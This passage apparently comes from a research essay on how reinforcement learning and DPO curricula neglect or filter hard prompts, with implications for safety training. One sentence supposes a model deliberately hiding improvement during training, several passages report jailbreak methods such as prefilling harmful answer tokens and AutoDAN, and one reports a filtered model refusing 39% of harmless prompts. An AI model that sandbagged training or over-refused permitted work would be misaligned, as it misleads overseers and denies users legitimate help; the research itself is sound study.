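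Finally, they left the unlearnable problems out until training on all the others had converged, then mixed them with an equal number of the earlier problems. After the same number of passes, the model did no better on the unlearnable problems than under ordinary training, and apparently no worse. Validation accuracy also fell when the unlearnable problems entered the mix. A learnability-driven curriculum would similarly introduce hard prompts late.

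### Why progress elsewhere does not carry over

To measure whether training on two problems, A and B, would move the model's parameters in the same direction, Chen, He and Zhao used the cosine similarity of their gradients:

similarity = (g_A · g_B) / (|g_A| × |g_B|)

The value is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. After one small update on problem A with learning rate η, the objective for problem B improves by approximately:

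η × |g_A| × |g_B| × similarity

If the gradients are equally long and their similarity is 0.7, training on A improves B 70% as much as training on B itself would. At a similarity of 0.1, it improves B only 10% as much.

The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each of 100 problems per group and averaged the gradients of the correct ones. For the small Qwen model, the gradients of easy problems had similarities above 0.7 with one another, so training on some of these problems also improves the rest. The gradients of unlearnable problems had low similarity with those of every group, including their own. One problem asked for the positive integer x that satisfies x(x + 1)(x + 2)(x + 3) + 1 = 379². GPT-5's versions changed little more than the numbers and letters, but their gradient similarity with the original was only 0.30.

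Low gradient similarity explains why skills don't transfer between problems, but not why training on the problem itself fails, since a gradient's similarity with itself is always 1. Chen, He and Zhao attribute both failures to flawed internal representations, meaning that the model doesn't process these problems in a way that supports general learning.

Part of the difference in similarity comes from the measurement. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) repeated much of the study with the 0.5-billion-parameter model. In 200 attempts, the model typically solved an unlearnable problem eight times and an easy one 65 times, so the average gradient of the unlearnable problem was much noisier. Noise points in random directions, which lowers the measured similarity. If the noise in one rollout's gradient had 25 times the squared length of the true average gradient,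 two problems with a true similarity of 0.5 would appear to have a similarity of 0.36 with 65 correct answers each, but only 0.12 with eight each.

When the number of correct answers varied between problems, easy problems had 2.3 times the similarity of unlearnable ones. The ratio fell to 1.5 when Chakma and colleagues used 11 correct answers for every problem. Only 28 of the 71 unlearnable problems had enough correct answers for this comparison, and they were probably the easier ones. A real difference seems to remain, but it is smaller than first measured.

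### Correct answers from bad reasoning

GPT-5-mini scored the coherence of the reasoning in rollouts with the right final answer, on a scale from 0 to 5. Before training, scores were clearly lower on unlearnable problems than on learnable ones, and the gap widened as training improved the reasoning on learnable problems.

One answer with a score of 1 was to a problem about a boy who earns $1 for his first hour of babysitting, $2 for the second and so on up to $6, after which the cycle starts again. The task was to find his earnings for 39 hours. The model added the first eight hours incorrectly, getting 22 instead of 24, then added 11 twice for no valid reason and multiplied the total by three. This gave $132, which happens to be correct. Rewarding this answer reinforces mistakes that would give the wrong result on almost any other problem.

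This could explain why more correct rollouts don't help. If the model reaches the right answer through a different accident each time, reinforcing one accident doesn't make the next more likely. This explanation fits less well with the supervised experiment, in which a stronger model wrote the solutions. Those solutions were also checked only for the final result, but their reasoning was presumably better.

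Safety training could also reward answers that are safe only by accident. A model might misread a disguised request for a weapon and give a harmless answer to a different question. A judge would rate the answer safe, so training would reinforce the misreading without teaching the model to recognize the dangerous request.

Chen, He and Zhao suggest correcting such problems before reinforcement learning, through mid-training, which continues a model's general training on a large, selected body of text. They compared Llama-3.2-3B with two versions mid-trained on 20 billion tokens. In both versions, hard problems had higher gradient similarity with other problems than in the original model. But the researchers didn't train these versions with reinforcement learning, so they didn't show that unlearnable problems became learnable. The mid-trained models may also have solved hard problems more often,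 and more correct answers alone would raise the measured similarity.

### Stuck or merely slow

Chakma and colleagues found that the small Qwen model does improve on the "unlearnable" problems. They used the problem groups the original study published for this model and trained it five times on 1,023 MATH problems. Each problem appeared about 6.7 times per run.

| Published group | Problems | Rise in success rate per 100 steps | Mixed groups per problem and run |
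|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearnable | 156 | 3.3 points | 2.1 |
| Learnable | 159 | 11.0 points | 3.1 |
| Easy | 586 | 36.7 points | 5.3 |

A separate test of the model before training and after 120 steps showed a larger gain on the unlearnable problems, of 12 to 13 points in every run. Both measurements show an improvement, but its true size is uncertain because they differ.

The last column helps separate neglect from a weak response to training. Unlearnable problems produced only two thirds as many mixed groups as learnable ones, so the model had fewer chances to learn from them. If they had produced equally many, with the same gain from each, their success rate would have risen by about 4.8 points per 100 steps, still less than half the rate for learnable problems. This estimate is rough because some of the improvement comes from training on other problems. However, 35 of the unlearnable problems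 had at least as many mixed groups as the average learnable problem, and they also improved slowly. A lack of useful samples therefore explains part of the gap, and a weaker response to each sample explains the rest.

A curriculum that evaluates each prompt separately would probably miss such slow progress. With 32 rollouts before and after training, the standard error of the change on a prompt with a success rate near 5% is about five points, which is larger than the gain over 100 steps. For the average change over 156 prompts, the standard error is only 0.4 points, so the gain is clear. Grouping similar prompts could therefore reveal that a behavior is changing slowly, provided the group doesn't also contain prompts that improve quickly.

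The group of unlearnable problems is also hard to reproduce. The original rule removes a problem if any run found no correct rollout. With five runs instead of three, this rule left 74 problems. When Chakma and colleagues removed a problem only if all five runs found no correct rollout, 228 were left. They also tested the same model twice, with 32 answers per problem, and only 80% of the problems on either list of hard problems were on both. The researchers estimate that this overlap would be 63% with eight answers per problem, the number that many curricula use, and that reaching 90% would take about 240.

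The label "never solved" can be just as misleading. The original rule would have removed 218 problems because no rollout was correct, but the model later solved 116 of them at least once in 128 attempts. Fewer problems count as unsolved under a stricter test. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) found that Qwen3-1.7B failed all 64 attempts on about 7% of 2,000 competition problems, and most of these remained inert during training.

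These results don't fully overturn the original finding. Chakma and colleagues used only one model and limited answers to about a fifth of the original length. They also don't explain why training on unlearnable problems alone had so little effect. Chen, He and Zhao mention that the success rate on some unlearnable problems rises sharply if training continues long enough, but validation accuracy then falls, which again suggests memorization.

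### What skipping saves and what it hides

If extra training on a prompt doesn't help, a curriculum that skips it saves compute and doesn't cause the model's failure on it. Zhou and colleagues left out math problems that a model had already mastered, those on which it stayed near zero and those on which it got worse. Training on the remaining 41% matched the accuracy of training on the full set in 3.6 times fewer steps. Identifying which problems to keep required a full training run, so the researchers also developed a way to estimate this from a short trial.

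Their sampling rule uses this estimate to reduce, but not stop, training on problems the model isn't learning. A problem whose success rate rises from 0% to 10% in the trial gets a weight of 0.5, and one whose rate stays flat gets the minimum of 0.05. The second problem is still sampled a tenth as often as the first, which leaves some chance of finding out later that the model has started to learn it.

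In a test by Chakma and colleagues, hard problems added almost nothing to training, as measured by accuracy on 2,000 new problems. Accuracy was 45.1% after training on all 1,023 problems and 45.0% after training without the 404 that were labeled hard in at least one run. Removing 404 problems at random instead lowered it to 44.5%.

But accuracy on new problems doesn't measure accuracy on the dropped ones, which in safety training may be the most dangerous. Suppose a model has ten unsafe behaviors, and training raises the safe rate to 98% on nine of them but leaves it at 5% on the tenth. Sampling all ten equally would show an average safe rate of 89% during training, which would alert the developer. A curriculum that had stopped sampling the tenth behavior would not have caused the failure, but it would show an average of 98% and so hide the failure from the developer.

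Hard problems can also have benefits that their own success rates don't show. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on different parts of MATH and measured the share of test problems it could solve at least once in 128 attempts.

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
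| Easy only | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Hard only | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

Reward on the hard problems barely rose during training, yet the model trained on them could solve more of the test problems than the models trained on easy or mixed ones. Its gains over the original model were small, and it did worse than the original on Minerva. With longer training on hard problems, the model kept learning to solve problems it couldn't solve before, but it lost the ability to solve easier ones.

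Nguyen and colleagues say progress is slow because reinforcement learning changes a model's internal features very little. It mostly improves how the model uses what it has already learned, which is enough for easy problems. Hard problems may require new features, which take much longer to develop.

One safe answer in 128 attempts would not make a model safe, but later training could reinforce it. A curriculum that never trains on such prompts could miss this preparatory stage. The forgetting also suggests that concentrating on one behavior that is slow to unlearn could bring back others that training had already corrected.

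None of these experiments involved unsafe behavior, and the trained models were fairly small (at most 8 billion parameters). Refusing a request is often simpler than solving a competition problem, and the refusals in *CHASE* seemed to generalize easily across prompts. Unresponsive prompts may therefore be rarer in safety training. They seem more likely where a safe answer requires knowledge or judgment, such as when correcting a patient's mistaken belief about a medicine.

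A developer could test whether a behavior is neglected or unresponsive to training by training a copy of the model on that behavior alone, with large sample groups, and testing it on new prompts of the same kind. If the safe rate rises, the behavior needs a larger share of the training budget. If the rate stays flat, the developer has to change the training signal or the model itself, or restrict what the deployed model can do. The rate could also stay flat because the model deliberately avoids showing improvement.

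## Preference training and the pairs a model learns last

Preference training supplies a good answer to every prompt, even if the model never samples one. But training on a pair doesn't guarantee that the model will come to favor the good answer.

In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the preferred answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Most of the open preference-trained models they tested scored below 60% on common datasets. They also trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, and tracked which pairs changed order. In a Pythia run, the loss fell steadily, but at the point of lowest validation loss, where a developer would normally stop, training had corrected fewer than 10%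 of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. It had mostly widened the margin on pairs already in the right order.

The experiment used small, old models and only one dataset. Each pair in the dataset has a single human judgment, so some of the pairs that didn't flip were probably mislabeled. But the explanation for the result is mathematical and applies to any model trained with DPO.

### The condition for a flip

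Let c be the log-ratio by which the reference model favors the rejected answer, and m the log-ratio by which the model in training favors the preferred one:

c = log(π_ref(rejected) / π_ref(preferred))

m = log(π(preferred) / π(rejected))

In these terms, the DPO loss for the pair is:

loss = −log σ(β(m + c))

At the start, m = −c and the loss is 0.69. The pair flips when m reaches zero, where the loss is −log σ(βc). Because the loss falls as m rises, the pair is in the right order only if its loss is at or below that value. With β = 0.1, the loss has to fall to 0.31 for c = 10 and to 0.007 for c = 50.

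Long answers can easily reach a log-ratio of 50, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the preferred answer has 100 extra tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.6, those tokens alone add 51 to c. Chen, Malladi and colleagues found that the hardest pairs to learn were much longer than the easy ones.

In safety data, length often favors the safe answer instead, because many safe answers are short refusals. Suppose a model refuses a request in one fixed wording 1% of the time and otherwise writes one of countless long, harmful answers. Each harmful answer is far less likely than the refusal, so the model ranks every pair correctly, yet it still answers harmfully 99% of the time. Ranking accuracy therefore can't replace sampling answers to measure how often the model is safe.

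### How the loss treats slow pairs

DPO gives each pair a weight in the update:

weight = σ(−β(m + c))

The sum m + c is the pair's gain since the start of training. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, and the weight shrinks as the gain grows. DPO thus does the opposite of a progress-based curriculum, since it reduces the weight of pairs that the model learns quickly and leaves a pair that hasn't moved at its starting weight. If such a pair never flips, it is because the model responds too weakly to training on it, not because the loss gives it too little weight. The same was true of the math problems that stayed unlearned despite correct samples.

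A pair that does respond can still lose its weight too early, which Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call premature satisfaction in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*. The weight depends on how far the pair has moved from the reference model, so it shrinks even while the rejected answer is still more likely. The table shows the effect for β = 0.1. The last column assumes that each step moves a pair in proportion to its weight.

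| Reference model's log-ratio c | Loss at the flip | Weight at the flip, relative to the start | Steps to flip, relative to c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31 | 54% | 1× |
| 20 | 0.13 | 24% | 3× |
| 50 | 0.007 | 1.3% | 56× |

A pair that starts five times as far behind takes 56 times as long to flip. A better reference model helps less than one might expect. Yuan and colleagues tested three versions of Llama 3 8B as the reference, and even the best-aligned one misranked about 45% of pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset.

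HyPO modifies DPO by treating the reference model as neutral on pairs that it ranks wrongly. At c = 50, the weight on a pair starts at 0.99 and is still 0.5 when the model being trained begins to rank the pair correctly. On tests of general helpfulness, HyPO's average relative improvement over DPO was 41%. If the same holds for safety data, HyPO would direct more training to the prompts on which the original model most strongly favors an unsafe answer.

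*FocalPO* (2025) changes the loss in the opposite direction. It multiplies each pair's loss by a factor that approaches zero as σ(β(m + c)) does, so pairs that the model struggles to rank count less. If a behavior got worse during training, the pairs meant to correct it would then have less influence, even though more correction would be needed.

A model can reach a perfect margin in training without giving safer answers. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, describe three attempts to use DPO on two generations of a 1.7-billion-parameter model for Brazilian Portuguese. None stopped the model from complying with harmful requests. In one attempt, the training metric reached a perfect 1.0, but the model's freely generated answers didn't change. Supervised training on safe answers did work, and the 95% confidence interval for the final model's safety score had a lower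 bound of 94.1%.

One possible reason is that DPO can widen a margin just by making the rejected answer less likely. Chen, Malladi and colleagues point out that DPO sometimes lowers the probability of both answers, which makes other, possibly undesirable answers more likely. A model can learn to avoid the harmful answer in the data and give a different harmful answer instead.

### Removing the hardest pairs

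Since some pairs respond so little, a developer might save effort by leaving them out. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, found that this also improves the model's general performance. They first measured each pair's *learned step*, the training step after which

β × (m + c) > 0.4

holds for the rest of the run. With their β of 0.01, the log-ratio has to rise by 40 from wherever it started. A pair with c = 50 can therefore count as learned while the rejected answer is still more likely. The learned step measures change, so a filter based on it resembles a progress-based curriculum that makes its choice only once.

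Gao and colleagues measured the learned steps of 300 test pairs in 40 runs, using four models and ten subsets of the training data for each. The order in which models learned the pairs was remarkably consistent. Since computing learned steps requires testing after every update, the researchers then switched to a cheaper measure, validation loss:

1. Split the data in half at random and train a separate model on each half.
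2. Compute each pair's DPO loss under the model that did not train on it.
3. Repeat with two more random splits and average the three losses.
4. Rank the pairs by average loss and discard those with the highest.

For each of the four models, the average learned step and average validation loss had a correlation of at least 0.92.

Both measures use pairs that the model isn't training on. A high validation loss on a pair therefore means that training on other pairs did little to lower the loss on this one. It doesn't show that training on the pair itself would fail. If a safety dataset contains few pairs about medicine, those pairs could have a high loss because few of the others resemble them. The filter would then remove the only examples that could correct the behavior.

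The researchers kept the easiest 60% of Argilla, a dataset of about 7,000 pairs, and the easiest 50% of UltraFeedback. Four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters all performed better with the easy pairs than with the full data. The full method, Selective DPO, raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 general instructions, from 12.5% with ordinary DPO to 28.9% for Mistral-7B, and from 15.5% to 25.3% for Llama-3-8B. Part of this gain came from longer answers. After the benchmark's correction for length, the gains were 12 and 7 percentage points instead of roughly 16 and 10.

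Most of the benefit came from excluding the hard pairs. Ordering the easy ones by difficulty worked about as well as shuffling them, although other researchers have used an easy-to-hard order for safety pairs.

### Wrong labels or too little capacity

Hard pairs might hurt performance simply because their labels are wrong. Gao and colleagues tested this by reversing the labels on the hardest 40% of the Argilla pairs, and performance still declined when Mistral-7B reached them. This rules out only the possibility that most of the labels were wrong. If a quarter were wrong, reversing every label would leave three quarters wrong. In UltraFeedback, reversing only the labels that a reward model flagged as suspicious raised Mistral's win rate by less than a point.

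Changing the learning rate didn't prevent the decline either, nor did mixing randomly chosen pairs into every batch. The researchers concluded that hard pairs exceed what the model can learn. To test this, they trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on increasing shares of the Argilla data, adding the easiest pairs first. The best share was 64% for the model with 3 billion parameters, 71% for 7 billion and 81% for 14 billion, so the filter would discard 36% of the data for the smallest model and 19% for the largest.

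The printed examples suggest that both explanations are partly right. Near the point where performance began to fall, the labels were correct but the tasks required skills such as long addition or translation from Japanese to Filipino. Among the three hardest pairs, at least two seemed to have the wrong label. A safety developer would want to correct the mislabeled pairs and find a better way to teach the correctly labeled ones, but can't use validation loss to distinguish them.

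### What the win rate leaves out

AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to general instructions over GPT-4 Turbo's. It doesn't measure how the model behaves on prompts like those in the discarded pairs. Gao and colleagues also tested their models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and math was a common subject among the difficult pairs.

| Model | GSM8K before preference training | After DPO on all pairs | After DPO on the easiest half |
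|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 40.7% | 30.4% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 50.6% | 54.8% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.4% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 41.9% | 44.4% | 43.7% |

All four models did worse at math with the filter than without it. Mistral's score halved even as its win rate more than doubled. Some of that drop was due to format, because the model often gave the correct answer in a conversational style that the test didn't accept. But the researchers also blame the missing pairs, and keeping 60% of the data instead of 50% brought the score back up to 28.6%. Safety developers should worry about this pattern, in which average performance improves while a skill that lost training pairs to the filter gets worse. However, the evidence comes from math, and the effect was small for Gemma.

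Discarding pairs can even reverse a preference. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that DPO's result can depend on how often each comparison appears if the model isn't flexible enough to represent the true preferences. In their example, answers A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the model starts with equal probabilities for all three. It has only one adjustable number, θ, which raises A while lowering B:

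probabilities of A, B, C ∝ e^θ, e^(−θ), 1

If nearly all the data compares A with C, training raises θ to favor A over C, and B, the best answer, becomes less likely. At θ = 0.5, the probabilities of A, B and C are 51%, 19% and 31%, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.88. Every label is correct, but comparisons that include B are too rare to prevent this. Language models have far more parameters, so the example shows only that this can happen. A filter that discards most of the pairs about one behavior also changes the mix of comparisons.

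### Keeping the hardest pairs instead

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend the opposite rule. They compute β(m + c) for each pair using an existing aligned model, then train a new model on the 10% of pairs with the lowest values. They argue that a model learns the most from these pairs because they have the largest weights in the DPO update.

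On UltraFeedback, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs had a win rate of 19.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 16.8% for the full data and 15.7% for the filter of Gao and colleagues. Qi and colleagues also trained reward models and measured how often they preferred the right answer in safety comparisons:

| Dataset | All pairs | Hardest 10% | 10% chosen by the filter of Gao and colleagues |
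|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 79.1% | 80.6% | 78.0% |
| Skywork | 80.1% | 84.5% | 79.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 74.2% | 76.3% | 75.4% |
| RLHFlow | 80.8% | 82.2% | 79.4% |

The hardest pairs gave the best safety score on all four datasets. However, a reward model only judges answers, and a language model may learn to recognize a safe answer long before it reliably gives one. The comparison also puts Gao and colleagues' filter at a disadvantage by keeping only 10% of pairs. They kept 50% of UltraFeedback and warn that keeping too few pairs limits training to the simplest examples.

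The two results still conflict, because one method trains on many of the pairs that the other would discard. The models used to select pairs may account for some of the difference, since a pair that is hard for one model can be easy for another. Qi and colleagues selected pairs with a model that had already been through preference training, whereas Gao and colleagues trained their selectors on half of the same dataset.

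*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) also rejects a simple division of pairs into good and bad data. It uses yet another definition of "hard", in which a pair is hard if its two answers have similar ratings in the dataset. Gao and colleagues found that rating gaps did not reliably predict validation loss. In safety data, a pair with an obvious refusal and an obviously harmful answer would have a large rating gap, but a model could still be slow to learn it.

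### Filters on safety data

Developers already filter safety pairs, usually by a judge's scores. For the Japanese model family LLM-jp-4, they sampled several answers to each prompt, rated their safety from 1 to 5, and kept the prompt only if the best answer scored above 3 and at least one point above the worst (*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, 2026). *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) likewise requires a clear safety gap and a preferred answer that is acceptably safe, because unclear pairs can destabilize training. *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026) uses only prompts whose answers vary enough in helpfulness or safety.

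These rules make sense because a pair of two unsafe answers would teach the model to give the slightly less harmful one. But when the model writes both answers, a prompt it rarely answers safely can drop out of training after a few unsafe samples, as in reinforcement learning. Such prompts need a safe answer from another source.

Zhang, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *DOG-DPO*, tested the filter of Gao and colleagues on safety data. They used each of several methods to select 30,000 pairs from the 259,000 in five safety datasets. Their own method, DOG-D, compares the model's internal representations of the two answers in each pair and chooses pairs whose differences are large and point in varied directions. The table gives the average attack success rate on four sets of harmful prompts.

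| Training pairs | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.4% | 38.5% |
| 30,000 at random | 18.9% | 30.8% |
| 30,000 chosen by the filter of Gao and colleagues | 8.4% | 21.1% |
| 30,000 chosen by DOG-D | 3.4% | 22.8% |
| All 259,000 | 2.3% | 25.6% |

The filter did much better than random selection on both models. It also beat training on the full data on the smaller model, but on the larger one it left more than three times as many successful attacks as the full data did. This fits the idea that larger models benefit from harder pairs, though a comparison of two models from different families isn't enough to establish it. The filter kept only 12% of the data, so some of the gap on Llama may come from less training.

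Results were uneven for a third model, Llama-3.1-8B. After training on the filtered pairs, its attack success rate was zero on three of the four tests but 11.7% on the fourth, which used XSTest, about twice the original model's 6.0%. The filtered model also refused 39% of the harmless prompts in WildJailbreak. One possible explanation is that the easiest safety pairs combine openly harmful requests with flat refusals. A model trained mostly on these could learn to refuse whatever looks alarming and miss harmful requests that look ordinary.

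Zhang and colleagues also varied how heavily DOG-D weighted the size of the difference between two answers relative to variety. When it selected by size alone, it chose pairs that they describe as uniformly easy. Attack success on WildJailbreak was then 25.5%, compared with 10.5% when variety had most of the weight. On AutoDAN, which searches for wordings that get past a model's defenses, the rates were 21.4% and 2.9%. With the same number of pairs, choosing only the clearest safety pairs thus left the model more open to disguised requests.

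None of these experiments reports the unsafe rate on prompts like those in the discarded pairs. *Safety Is Not Universal* (2026) comes closer by leaving out a known part of the data. The researchers trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters using DPO. In each pair, the rejected answer was the model's own harmful output and the preferred one was a refusal written by Gemini. When they left out every prompt about Native Americans, the model's defense rate on about 2,000 such prompts still rose from 32% to 73%. In a separate run, they left out logical rationalization, the jailbreak strategy to which the model was most vulnerable, and the defense rate against it rose from 6% to 39%.

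Training on other pairs therefore prevented 60% of the failures in the first case but only 35% in the second. The model's most persistent weakness improved considerably without any pairs that targeted it, but 61% of the attacks still succeeded. A third run that included those pairs would show how many of the remaining failures they prevent.

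## An easy-to-hard curriculum for refusing harmful requests

A developer can postpone hard pairs instead of discarding them. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained models with DPO on easy pairs first and hard ones later. Compared with ordinary DPO, their curriculum, Staged-Competence, lowered the rate of harmful responses from 23.5% to 9.9% and the success rate of jailbreak attacks from 37.4% to 20.9%. The paper breaks down the remaining harmful responses by type of harm, which makes it unusually useful for judging whether a curriculum neglects some behaviors.

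### Three stages and a growing pool

Kumar and colleagues started from versions of LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B without their original refusal training. These models gave harmful responses to about 85% of the test requests.

The researchers made their training data by cleaning two widely used preference datasets. In one, 82% of the preferred answers were unsafe, because annotators had marked only which of two answers was safer. In the other, 87% of the rejected answers were safe. Only 10,931 of the 92,840 pairs combined a safe preferred answer with an unsafe rejected one. The cleaning makes it less likely that the hardest pairs are just mislabeled.

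The curriculum then ranks the pairs by difficulty:

1. Sample one answer to each prompt from the model before training.
2. Use a small sentence encoder, which turns text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, to compare this answer with the preferred and rejected ones.
3. Rank a pair as easier the closer the model's answer is to the preferred answer, relative to the rejected one.
4. Split the ranking into three stages of equal size and train on the easiest stage first.

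Within each stage, the pool of available pairs also grows from easy to hard. At step t of a stage with T steps, the pool contains the easiest share c(t) of its pairs:

c(t) = √((1 − c₀²) × t/T + c₀²)

The starting share c₀ is 0.01, so the pool begins with the easiest 1% of the stage. It grows to 50% of the stage after a quarter of the steps and 90% after 81% of them. c(t) depends only on the step number, not on any measurement of what the model has learned, although the method's name refers to it as the model's competence.

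After each stage, the trained model becomes the reference model for the next one. This can help with what Yuan and colleagues call premature satisfaction. For example, a pair's rejected answer might start with a log-ratio of 50 in its favor. If training on easier pairs reduces that to 20, the pair's weight in the DPO update falls from 0.5 to 0.05 with β at 0.1, although the model still gives the unsafe answer a much higher probability. Updating the reference model restores the weight to 0.5 before the pair's own stage begins.

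### Fewer harmful responses on all three models

Kumar and colleagues trained each model three times and tested it on three sets of harmful requests (AdvBench, SorryBench and HEx-PHI). These requests differ considerably from the training prompts, and a simple classifier could tell the two apart almost perfectly.

Staged-Competence had the lowest average rate of harmful responses on every combination of model and test set. The rate fell most for Qwen3-8B, from 38% to 13%. It fell from 22% to 14% for LLaMA-3-8B and from 10% to 3% for Yi-1.5-9B. Over-refusal on XSTest stayed below 2%, while scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by one to three percentage points.

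The curriculum also reduced the success of all five jailbreak attacks. One of them inserts the first 20 tokens of a harmful answer and lets the model continue, which works well on models that have learned to refuse only in their opening words. Its success rate on Qwen3-8B fell from 60% to 24%. After the curriculum, the models also assigned much lower probability to unsafe tokens later in the answer.

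GPT-4o-mini judged all the responses, and Kumar and colleagues compared 200 of its judgments with human labels. Of the 100 responses it rated safe, 13 were unsafe, while only one of the 100 it rated unsafe was safe. The researchers infer that their improvement is, if anything, an underestimate, which would be true if the judge missed the same share of unsafe responses under both methods. But if 13% of the responses it rated safe were unsafe under both, the true rates of unsafe responses would be about 33% with ordinary DPO and 22% with the curriculum. The improvement would then be slightly smaller, and more than twice as many unsafe responses would remain after the curriculum as the judge counted. The 13% is probably too high for the trained models, because the sample also included responses from the models before training.

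### How often training visits the hardest pairs

The schedule gives each stage a third of the training, but it divides that third very unevenly. The paper doesn't report how often each pair appeared in training, so the following estimates come from the formula for c(t) and assume that every pair in the pool is equally likely at each draw.

Let d be a pair's difficulty rank within its stage, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. The pair enters the pool when c(t) reaches d. While it is in the pool, its chance of selection is 1/c(t) times what it would be under uniform sampling of the stage. Adding up these chances over the rest of the stage gives:

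exposure relative to uniform = 2 × (1 − max(d, c₀)) / (1 − c₀²)

With c₀ at 0.01, this is almost exactly 2 × (1 − d). Each stage has about 2,460 pairs and makes five times as many draws, so uniform sampling would draw each pair five times on average.

| Difficulty rank within the stage | Exposure relative to uniform | Expected visits | Chance of no visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (easiest) | 1.98 | 9.9 | under 0.01% |
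| 0.5 | 1.00 | 5.0 | 0.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 90% |

The hardest tenth of a stage gets 1% of the stage's draws, and the model never trains on about 63% of the pairs in that tenth. Across the whole dataset, it would miss about one pair in ten. A developer who uses this schedule may therefore wrongly believe that the model has trained on all the data.

Overall, the three stages still give the hardest pairs more draws than a single stage would. The hardest tenth of the whole dataset is the hardest 30% of the last stage, so it gets 9% of that stage's draws and 3% of all draws. Kumar and colleagues also tested Sqrt-Competence, which uses the same growing pool in a single stage and gives these pairs only 1% of all draws.

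Two other methods in the comparison train on every pair equally often. The Sequential method uses a fixed order from easy to hard. Curri-DPO uses three stages and updates the reference model, but shuffles the pairs within each stage.

| Method | Share of draws for the hardest tenth of all pairs | Average rate of harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 10% | 23.5% |
| Sequential | 10% | 19.3% |
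| Curri-DPO | 10% | 19.1% |
| Sqrt-Competence | 1% | 13.9% |
| Staged-Competence | 3% | 9.9% |

The two methods that train on the hardest pairs least often have the lowest rates of harmful responses. Staged-Competence and Curri-DPO differ only in how they sample within a stage, yet Curri-DPO's rate is almost twice as high. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that removing hard pairs can improve average performance. However, the growing pool also changes the order of the pairs and repeats the easiest ones about ten times, so the comparison doesn't show which of these changes helped. Training on the hardest pairs extra times at the end of each stage would separate the effect of their order from that of their low exposure.

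An average can also improve without any improvement on the hardest prompts, and Kumar and colleagues don't report harmful responses by difficulty. They do report that Staged-Competence moved LLaMA-3-8B in the right direction on 90% of held-out pairs from the same dataset, compared with 89% for ordinary DPO. But a model could score 90% without learning anything useful about the hardest tenth of pairs.

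Missing some pairs would matter little if the model could learn the same behavior from the others. Kumar and colleagues tested how much data the curriculum needs by removing a random half of the pairs from each stage. The rate of harmful responses rose only from 11% to 12% on LLaMA-3-8B, but from 4% to 46% on Qwen3-8B, which was worse than ordinary DPO on all the data. These were single runs, and halving the data also reduced the number of training steps. Still, the Qwen3-8B result is a reason not to assume that the missed pairs are redundant.

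### What remains in each harm category

Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to sort the training and test prompts into harm categories. Categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts accounted for 39% of the test prompts. In these categories, the rate of harmful responses fell from 29.7% with ordinary DPO to 7.5% with the curriculum. In the other categories, it fell from 16.5% to 4.4%.

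The thinly covered categories improved by more percentage points, but they also started with higher rates of harmful responses. The curriculum removed 75% of the harmful responses in those categories and 73% in the others. The table lists the categories by how much harm remained.

| Harm category | Share of training prompts | Harmful with ordinary DPO | Harmful with Staged-Competence | Relative reduction |
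|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other or not clearly harmful | 10.6% | 51.8% | 32.1% | 38% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 1.3% | 42.3% | 18.7% | 56% |
| Political campaigning | 1.7% | 43.5% | 15.0% | 66% |
| Adult sexual content | 2.1% | 19.3% | 9.3% | 52% |
| Economic harm | 3.4% | 32.6% | 8.2% | 75% |
| Privacy violation | 10.0% | 9.8% | 5.3% | 46% |
| Fraud and deception | 2.5% | 36.2% | 4.5% | 88% |
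| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1% | 24.2% | 3.8% | 84% |
| Illegal activity | 26.1% | 21.6% | 2.6% | 88% |
| Physical harm | 12.2% | 8.3% | 1.9% | 77% |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 27.4% | 7.1% | 1.4% | 80% |
| Child sexual abuse | 0.9% | 0% | 0% | – |

No category had a higher rate with the curriculum than with ordinary DPO, which is evidence against neglect, at least for this curriculum. The three categories that were worst after ordinary DPO all improved by at least 19 percentage points.

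But harmful responses in those three categories fell by proportionally less than the 74% reduction across the whole test set. The three categories make up 12% of the test prompts, but accounted for 25% of the harmful responses after ordinary DPO and 46% after the curriculum. The curriculum therefore left far fewer harmful responses overall, but a larger share of them were in the categories where ordinary training had also worked worst. Some of this may come from the judge, because it is debatable whether answering a request that is "not clearly harmful" should count as a failure.

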